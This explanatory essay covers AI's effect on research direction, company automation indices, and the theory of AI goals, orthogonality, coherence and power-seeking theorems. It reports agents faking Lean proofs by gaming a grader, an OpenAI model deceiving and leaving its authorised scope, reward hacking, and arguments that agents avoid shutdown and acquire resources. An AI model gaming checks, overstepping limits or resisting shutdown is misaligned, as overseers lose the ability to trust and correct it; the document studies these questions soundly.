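*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI and the direction of science. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers wanted to study scientists who use AI, so they left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop it. They trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted papers from titles and abstracts, and checked its judgements against those of human experts. The model scored 0.875, where 1 means that it found every AI-assisted paper and made no false identifications. It classed 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as AI-assisted.

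To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured how wide a region each batch covered. The typical batch of AI-assisted papers covered a region 4.63% narrower than the typical batch of other papers did. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

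The researchers also looked at later papers that cite the same earlier one. When the earlier paper used AI, the later ones cited each other 22% less often. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" of scientists who gather around a popular paper without engaging much with each other's work. Yet together, the later papers citing an AI-assisted paper covered slightly more ground than those citing an ordinary one. The narrowing therefore seems to come from which topics scientists use AI to study. The best predictor of AI use that Hao and colleagues found was how much data a topic has. Funding priorities, for example, made almost no difference.

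Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, receive almost five times as many citations and become project leaders 1.37 years sooner. These advantages give individual scientists a reason to choose topics that suit the tools, even if science as a whole would gain from more variety. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are often scarce, might then receive less attention.

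The 4.63% figure compares AI-assisted papers with other papers. Fewer than one paper in a hundred is AI-assisted, so science as a whole cannot have narrowed by anything like that much. Papers that use the same methods may also lie closer together partly because their abstracts share a vocabulary. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and that their classifier misses AI use that isn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. Most of their evidence concerns older tools such as image classifiers, and their results for chatbots and agents are preliminary. A general-purpose agent might depend less on large datasets, or it might draw far more scientists towards whatever it does best. Some narrowing could be useful, because overlapping work helps scientists check results and find practical solutions.

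### What the AI companies delegate

The scientists in that study chose their own topics, and the leading AI companies maintain that their staff still do too. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its name for a system that people direct and that can finish clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. "People still set our research priorities", the company wrote, adding that people judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

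OpenAI's usage data fit that description. The company sorted the text its coding agents produced into six kinds of work defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Very little of it was high-level planning. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But the volume of text is a poor measure of influence over direction, because an instruction to switch projects can be one short sentence, while a program that repairs a database may produce thousands of lines.

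Anthropic's figures are easier to misunderstand. The company reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. This figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" is AL4, which Raj explains as AI being able to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

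According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI would identify the problem and decide what work to do only at AL5. Someone at Anthropic still chose the tasks that Claude leads. At AL4, people choose the question but leave many of the smaller decisions to the AI. For example, if a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model's mathematics scores have fallen, the agent chooses which causes to investigate and when to stop looking.

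According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and other documents from July and grouping them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The rise since February is probably too large for rating errors to explain entirely, but the exact figure of 26% is much less certain.

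### Agents with a research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents by giving each one a research question and leaving everything else to it. The questions were central to two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

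The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' early ideas were similar to those of the original researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated weak negative results as real findings and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Each agent finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems had reviewed the work and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and continued as before.

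If these agents controlled a laboratory's agenda, its research would probably drift towards small, safe questions. Poor judgement about which ideas deserve more effort would be enough to cause this, even if the agents didn't prefer such questions. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same faults, so the faults are less likely to be specific to one model or one set of tools. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the result may not hold for long.

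### A simulated mathematics conference

AI agents that share results can redirect each other's work. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They gave 100 agents 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their instructions described them as peers at a scientific conference, according to the technology site tbreak. The instructions also forbade cheating. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof that the grading program accepted.

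*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that solved 37 problems properly in the first hour. One agent then discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a statement to make an unproven conjecture trivially true, and the grader accepted the result. The fake proof went into a shared library, where other agents looking for techniques found the method and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Nine agents used the trick freely, five used it after hesitating, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never found out about it.

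The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem closed to the other agents once one had submitted an accepted proof. The agents doing real mathematics therefore had less and less to work on. Some of the objectors complained through a feedback channel, but nobody monitored it during the run, according to passages from the paper that skybrian quotes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. The agents could not remove fake proofs or reopen problems.

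The group's research agenda changed because the grader's decisions determined both which problems stayed open and which methods the other agents read. Filtering and path dependence thus combined to change it within half an hour, and there is no sign that any agent was trying to do so. The same split between cheats and objectors appeared in separate runs, but every run used a weak grader, and human mathematicians would eventually have read the proofs. The shared library also helped the objectors, who could see the fraud because everyone could read the proofs. Paglieri and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents ways to dispute results, rather than only fixing each flaw in the grader.

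### Signs that AI sets the direction

A funder could test how much AI influences the direction of research by giving similar research groups the same priorities, randomly assigning them different AI models and comparing what they were studying a year later. If the topics depended more on the model than on the priorities, AI would be setting much of the direction. This test would be more informative than figures on how much of the work AI does, which don't show who chooses the topics.

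High approval rates would also need checking. If managers approve 95% of the projects that an AI system proposes, the proposals may be excellent, or the managers may have stopped reading them. A company could test this by adding a few deliberately poor proposals and seeing whether managers approve those as often. The volume of work makes unread proposals a realistic worry. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. Monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further review, Raj reports, but passes only about 50 to people. That software looks for dangerous behaviour and doesn't choose research topics. But if a company selected research ideas in the same way, its managers would be choosing from a very short list drawn up by software.

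People could also test their control over research by trying to redirect it. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its new flagship model, Astra, after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. Managers had redirected a large amount of research within days, whereas Myers found that scientists would expect millions of dollars to change their topics substantially. Moving chips from one model to another is easier than changing the questions people ask, but the episode is good evidence that OpenAI's managers still controlled where the computing power went. If an order like that had little effect, or if nobody could tell whether it had worked, the managers would have only formal authority.

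People could also hand over the direction of research gradually, through small choices that each seem unimportant. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. One of these is OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' work, which would be more useful if the company also reported how often its agents proposed a change of direction and how often people rejected the proposal.

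## How an AI system could come to have ends of its own

A flawed grader changed what DeepMind's agents worked on without any agent needing to aim at that result. Strong steering, by contrast, requires an AI system to have ends of its own. Arguments that it could acquire them draw on both philosophy and how developers train AI.

### What counts as an end

An AI system has an end of its own if a goal nobody gave it predicts its behaviour better than its instructions do and continues to predict it in new situations. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix bugs in its software, and the agent reserves far more computing power than the work requires. A single episode could be a mistake. The evidence that the agent has such a goal is stronger if it does the same when writing reports or planning deliveries, and stronger still if it finds another source of computing power after the company blocks the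 first.

Because this definition is about behaviour, it doesn't matter whether the system is conscious or how it works inside. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) similarly asks whether future systems will act as if they were calculating the best option, leaving aside whether they actually do so. The goals must also belong to the finished system. Bales and colleagues point out that a system doesn't necessarily pursue anything just because its developers have goals and use rewards in training.

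Anyone can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. For example, they could say that a stone lying on the ground has the goal of staying where it is. Attributing a goal to a system is useful only if it helps to predict what the system will do next.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a superintelligent system could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, although many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to realise that a cruel or pointless goal isn't worth pursuing. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and that one that urgently wanted to be stupid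 might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning his week. Bostrom makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI system could be superb at planning but lack whatever ability that understanding requires, or it could have a stronger desire.

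The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and it gives no estimate of how likely a bad goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that nearly all pairings of intelligence and goals are possible from the much stronger claim that all pairings are about equally likely. Bostrom defends only the weaker claim. The goals of real systems will depend on what developers intend, what material they train on and what the technology allows, a point that Bales and colleagues credit to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

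### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think the standard argument for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but they think the first is about *general* intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while the second is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the two premises use the word in different senses.

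Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. People sometimes revise their goals for ethical reasons, so a system that far surpasses people should be able to do so too. Instrumental intelligence, on the other hand, need not make a system dangerous. Computers already play Go far better than any person and threaten nobody, because they calculate nothing beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program that does look further. It works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also work out that killing everyone would be bad, since it seems arbitrary to allow it the first two thoughts but not the third.

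The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that the program could consider the third thought but would have no reason to accept it. If its only goal is to win at Go, "bad" can only mean "leading to fewer wins". The third thought is false by that standard, and a more intelligent system is better at rejecting claims it has reason to think false.

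He applies the same reasoning to changes of goal. Suppose a system that exists to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. If it expects to make a million by keeping its goal and a thousand by changing it, it will keep it. One exception is that a more powerful AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the system adopted the new goal, in which case changing would save more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that AI systems in fierce competition might rewrite their goals to bargain better, and might even end up with nearly identical ones. Goals chosen for bargaining would not necessarily be good for people.

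Häggström assumes that the system has one clear final goal for judging all others. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what they are, and an AI with a jumble of learned tendencies might be in the same position. Häggström also leaves open whether objective moral truths exist that could lead a machine to change its goals. So a system might revise a bad goal after reflection, though nobody has shown that it would.

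That is not enough to defend the objection, since the argument for catastrophe requires only that an AI be skilled at the tasks that bring power. Bales and colleagues point out that many people in history have had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without ever questioning their goals. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that purely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

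### How training could produce unwanted goals

If almost any goal is possible, the goals that systems acquire depend on training. In *reinforcement learning*, developers let a system attempt a task without telling it how, score the result with a number called a reward, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This process can produce unwanted goals in two ways.

*Reward mis-specification* happens when the reward measures something other than what the designers want. Bales and colleagues describe a 2016 example in which researchers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely without winning. Suppose that finishing the race took two minutes and earned 1,000 points, while each circle took 20 seconds and earned 300. Circling for two minutes would earn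 1,800 points, so training would favour it over finishing the race.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is right. In a 2022 experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues, described in the same review, a system had to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it. When the researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. If the system had practised for 10,000 rounds and all of them had contained monsters, "avoid attacks" and "collect shields" would have led to much the same actions, so the system could not have learned from the rewards which goal was right. Shields were at first useful only as a means, but the system kept pursuing them after they had stopped being useful. Karnofsky's imagined research system comes to value electric power in much the same way.

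Both examples are old and involve small systems playing games. They show that training can go wrong in these ways, but they are poor evidence about how often it does so in today's much larger systems, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing before they receive any rewards of this kind.

### Coherence arguments

Some writers think that competence alone would make any advanced AI pursue a goal, however it was trained. Their argument starts from a *money pump*, a series of trades that is certain to leave someone worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with C, she will pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She then has C again and is three pence poorer.

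An agent that *maximises expected utility* cannot fall into this trap. It gives every possible result a number, its utility, and chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*).

*s* stands for each way the world might be, Cr(*s*) is how probable the agent thinks *s* is, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* if *s* is true. If an agent values only money, a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 or loses £4 is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3, so the agent should accept it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four conditions.

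| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is. |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead. |

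The coherence argument starts from the claim that an agent that breaks any of these conditions is open to a money pump, a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that together lose it money for nothing. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and a competent system wouldn't accept such losses. Supporters of the argument conclude that advanced AI will act like a maximiser, which they expect to seek resources and resist being switched off.

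In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) went through the theorems that people usually cite for the first step and found none that proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, does not mention exploitation at all. This objection is partly about words, since the theorems exist and do describe a kind of coherence, but he has a more substantial objection about completeness. Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If the agent were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it may well still prefer neither, in which case it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

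Such an agent might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. It can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, so it would refuse the second swap. Thornley shows that, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades it will be offered, following this rule never requires it to act against a preference. The agent then avoids every money pump that exploits its incomplete preferences, and it still isn't a maximiser.

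Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works after all, at least for predicting how AI will behave, so he attacks continuity instead. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on, however small the risk. Such an agent violates continuity, which may seem odd, but each penny buys it a lower risk, so nobody has exploited it for a certain loss. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Bales also rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation and that people could predict what a maximiser would do.

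The last of these matters most here, because even a proof that advanced AI must maximise something would not establish what it maximised. A system that got its highest utility from answering the current question and then stopping would satisfy all four conditions. Coherence arguments therefore give little reason to expect unwanted ends, and the case for premise 3 rests mainly on training.

### Systems that understand what people mean

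Modern AI may be much less likely to acquire bad goals in training than the boat and the shield collector were. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that *language agents*, language models equipped to act on their own, reduce the risk of catastrophe. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, they think language models understand morality well enough to be far less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Developers can now state a goal in ordinary language instead of translating it into points in a game, and the system can interpret the words as people usually mean them.

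Thorstad tested a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of drugs. He gave GPT-4o, by then an old model, the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused and explained that the aim was to save lives without causing needless harm.

This is good evidence that the model understood the goal, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it had the means. In the DeepMind experiment, some copies of a single model refused to cheat and objected, so the model could evidently recognise cheating, but other copies cheated.

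Thorstad's own argument is about the size of the error. He accepts that some misalignment is almost certain, but a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned and harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care so little about people losing control of their future that it would let this happen to get something else. He argues that misgeneralisation shrinks as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, much as it does in people. A system trained on only a few game levels may confuse collecting keys with opening chests, but one trained on writing about nearly every subject can explain why that would be a mistake. He knows of no real case of misgeneralisation close to the scale that the argument for catastrophe requires.

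Wider training does help to reveal wrong goals. If a wrong goal changes a system's behaviour in one situation out of a hundred, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen situations would all miss it is about 1 in 23,000. If it changes behaviour in one situation out of a thousand, the chance rises to 37%. And if it matters only in situations that developers cannot reproduce, more training of the same kind won't reveal it. Having real power over a laboratory or an economy may be such a situation, because a system can practise it only in simulations. Thorstad grants that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, partly because a system that had them might have reason to hide them. His argument makes small errors look much more likely than catastrophic ones, but it is weakest in the cases that would matter most.

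### Services without an overall goal

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI needs to be an agent with plans for the world. He describes a collection of services, each performing a limited task such as translating a text. Developing new services is one of those tasks, so the collection could extend itself until it covered everything people want done, at a superhuman level. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

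In drug research, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third predict side effects, while people chose which disease to work on. Each service would finish when it delivered its result. Together, the services could greatly speed up medicine without any of them preferring one future to another. Drexler also argues that a system of rational agents need not act as a single agent, so the whole might not behave like a maximiser even if each part did.

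In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) give two replies to an earlier version of Drexler's view. The first, taken from Bostrom and the writer Gwern, is that companies will find it hard to resist building agents, because a system becomes more useful as people hand it more of the work. The second is that a collection of specialised tools might behave like an agent even if no single tool does. In his own report, Drexler warns that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and he says people need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

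The first reply was largely right. AI companies now sell agents and run tens of thousands of them in their own research. But most of these agents work on tasks that people give them and stop when they finish, as Drexler's services would. An agent that stops after an afternoon's work can do little to pursue a lasting end, unless the same tendency recurs in every copy and the copies build on each other's results.

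### Evidence from 2026

The leading companies have reported mixed findings about their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". That month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI was concerned about deception and about the model's failure, in internal tests, to stay reliably within its authorised scope.

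A company can find unwanted goals in a model and still give it a low risk rating, because risk also depends on what the model can do and on the safeguards around it. Even a model with a lasting goal of its own could pose little danger for now.

OpenAI's findings are direct evidence of misalignment, since the company wanted the model to stay within its authority and it didn't. It is much less clear whether the model had a lasting goal. If training rewards finished tasks more reliably than it penalises broken rules, a model may learn to break rules to finish. The assigned task would then still be the best predictor of what the model did. Deception can arise in the same way, when a model earns approval by falsely reporting that a job is complete.

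Better evidence would come from cases where the supposed goal conflicts with the assigned task. A developer could give a model many unrelated jobs in which acquiring extra access would slow the work and lower its score. A model that was only cutting corners to finish would leave the access alone. If the model kept acquiring access under different instructions, even though this hurt its performance on every job, the simplest explanation would be that it had a goal of its own. The test would work only if the model behaved the same way when it could tell it was being tested, and developers have less reason to assume this of a model that deceives them.

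## What the theory of instrumental convergence proves

If a test like that exposed a model with a goal of its own, people might not need to know the goal to predict some of the model's behaviour, because some things are useful for almost any goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's statement of it, attaining certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He listed five:

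- *Self-preservation.* An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal.
- *Goal-content integrity.* An agent whose final goals change will work towards something else.
- *Cognitive enhancement.* An agent that reasons better will choose better means.
- *Technological perfection.* Better tools achieve more with the same inputs.
- *Resource acquisition.* Energy, materials and money are useful for most projects.

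Omohundro's earlier argument began with a chess-playing robot, as Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026) recounts in *The Veto Variable*. Omohundro predicted that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Each of these actions could help it win, though nobody would have programmed it to do them.

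Both arguments infer what an agent will do from what would help it, but Thorstad treats these as separate claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to shutdown. Avoiding shutdown may help with one of an agent's goals and hinder others, so predicting whether the agent will avoid it requires some knowledge of those other goals and how much weight they carry. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that helping, or "promoting", a goal also needs a definition.

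The mathematical versions of the thesis deal with these problems by assumption. They combine everything an agent cares about into a single score, and something helps the agent if it raises the agent's expected score. A rational agent in these models always does whatever helps it most.

### Power in a small world

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and it collects a reward that depends on the state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% as much as the same reward now. The agent always chooses the actions that bring the highest total discounted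 reward. Turner and colleagues use this optimal behavior as a stand-in for high intelligence.

Their formula for an agent's power in a state *s* is

Power(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V∗(s) − R(s)].

The reward function *R* represents one possible goal by giving every state a number. V∗(s) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in *s* could collect under *R*, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and can no longer influence that reward. The factor at the front divides by the total weight on all later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). Power is therefore the average reward per future step that the agent could secure if it received a goal at random.

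The main example is small enough to check by hand. An agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never go back. Shutdown is a single state that the agent stays in forever. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one. If it visits the other, it has to return on the next step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

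| Position | What the agent can do | Power | Power at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay there | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left room | Stay in one state, or alternate between two | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0.59 |
| Right room | Settle in the better of two states | 2/3 | 0.67 |

A random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. The left room's average falls between these because, when its other state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every second step.

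These figures depend on the range of goals. If every goal in the range rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would be the most powerful position. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold for *most* reward functions. They define "most" by shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if, for every starting function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour that action as favour the alternative.

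Suppose an agent in the same example cares only about its average reward over the long run. It can stay permanently in any one of four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right. These four have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and every other state has a reward of 0. The agent settles in the state with the highest reward. In six of the 24 possible orders that state is shutdown, and in the other 18 the agent stays on. In 12 of those 18, it goes to the right room.

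The general proof works by swapping the rewards of different states. In an example from Thorstad, shutdown has a reward of 3, both states in the left-hand room have 2 and both in the right-hand room have 1, so the agent shuts down. If the rewards of shutdown and one of the right-hand states are swapped, the agent goes right instead. A swap like this turns each reward function that favours shutdown into one that doesn't, and no two of them become the same function. The functions that favour shutdown therefore cannot outnumber the rest.

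For agents that discount future rewards, the theorem requires the larger set of options to contain an exact relabelled copy of the smaller one, and few realistic environments meet this requirement. It is much easier to meet for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues apply this version of the theorem to Pac-Man, treating "game over" as a state that the player can never leave. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations and remain in them. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though most of them do not resemble the game's own scoring.

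Seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal, so the main theorem isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one action keeps three final states within reach and another keeps two of the three. The first gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions, because for those goals the more powerful position is a detour.

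The paper's results cover only agents that behave optimally and can see the whole state of their world, and real systems rarely do either. The paper's claim that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture, not a proven result. Some relabellings are also more likely than others in practice, according to the paper, because designers try to specify good rewards.

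### Agents that come out of training

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the agent need not behave optimally. Its choices only need to be *retargetable*, meaning that a change to its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose the agent in the example above picks at random between the two highest-scoring of the four states. Shutdown is among the top two in 12 of the 24 orders, and the agent picks it half the time, so it still shuts down in only a quarter of cases.

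A more serious gap is that developers don't choose goals at random, since they train systems to shape what they pursue. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap by counting only the goals that training leaves open. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was the best possible. For the system that went on collecting shields in a world without monsters, the set would have contained both "avoid attacks" and "collect shields".

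Krakovna and Kramar place the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and can reach only states it never met in training. Shuffling the rewards of these states doesn't affect the agent's training, so training cannot have ruled out any of the shuffled goals. If a goal compatible with training favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly makes carrying on better, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once in this model. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can enter on the next step and stay in is worth ten times its reward for a single visit.

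If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* partners that do not. The share of compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least

n/(n+1).

The share is at least 50% with one such state, 90% with nine and 99% with 99.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, that it values the future highly, and that rewards cannot be negative. Two further assumptions are much harder to accept: that training picks a goal from the compatible set at random, and that the agent can reach no familiar state from the new situation. A situation that never occurred in training may still resemble thousands that did. A language model trained on many texts about people switching off machines, and on following instructions to stop, has had relevant training before it receives its first real shutdown order. The theorem shows that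 good behaviour in training doesn't logically guarantee good behaviour later, but it gives no reason to believe the 99% figure in a real case.

### Decision trees instead of rewards

All these theorems concern agents that add up rewards over time. An earlier formal argument, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, assumes a world divided into regions. Their agent distributes resources among the regions, and its decisions determine what new resources it gets. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results with such detailed assumptions can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. He sets out to prove something more general.

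Tarsney uses decision trees. A tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and every branch ends in a final outcome. Each plan the agent could follow gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. From any position in the tree, the agent can bring about some lotteries and not others. The agent maximises expected utility, using a function that scores each outcome from 0 to 1.

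To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws this function at random. He assumes only that the draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no region of possible scores, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. In the simplest case, one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and more. Suppose position Y leads to outcome A, and position X offers a choice between A and B. Ignoring ties, half of all agents with random preferences prefer B and go to X. The other half prefer A, which they can get from either position, so they choose between X and Y with equal probability. Three-quarters of the agents therefore choose X.

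The result is stronger if X expands the agent's options in every direction. Let Y give equal chances of A, B and C, and let X allow the agent to shift up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent with any preference among them will choose X, and will even accept a small enough risk of something it dislikes to get X. Money, energy and computing power can have roughly this effect, since they improve an agent's chances at most things it might try.

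Tarsney derives some of Bostrom's list from these two results. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery left. A surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many options and normally more. Free information can't shrink an agent's options either, because the agent can ignore it. Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his proofs are elementary but points out that they cover survival and information and show that agents would take risks for power.

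Real choices are seldom this clear, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney extends his results to some of these cases by relabelling outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues relabel rewards. He also proves that the results can't be extended to every case, because there is no ranking of all possible positions, by power or by anything else, that random agents will always tend to follow.

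His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent with the power to *veto* rules out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent with the power to *boost* raises one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

| Agent | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
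| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

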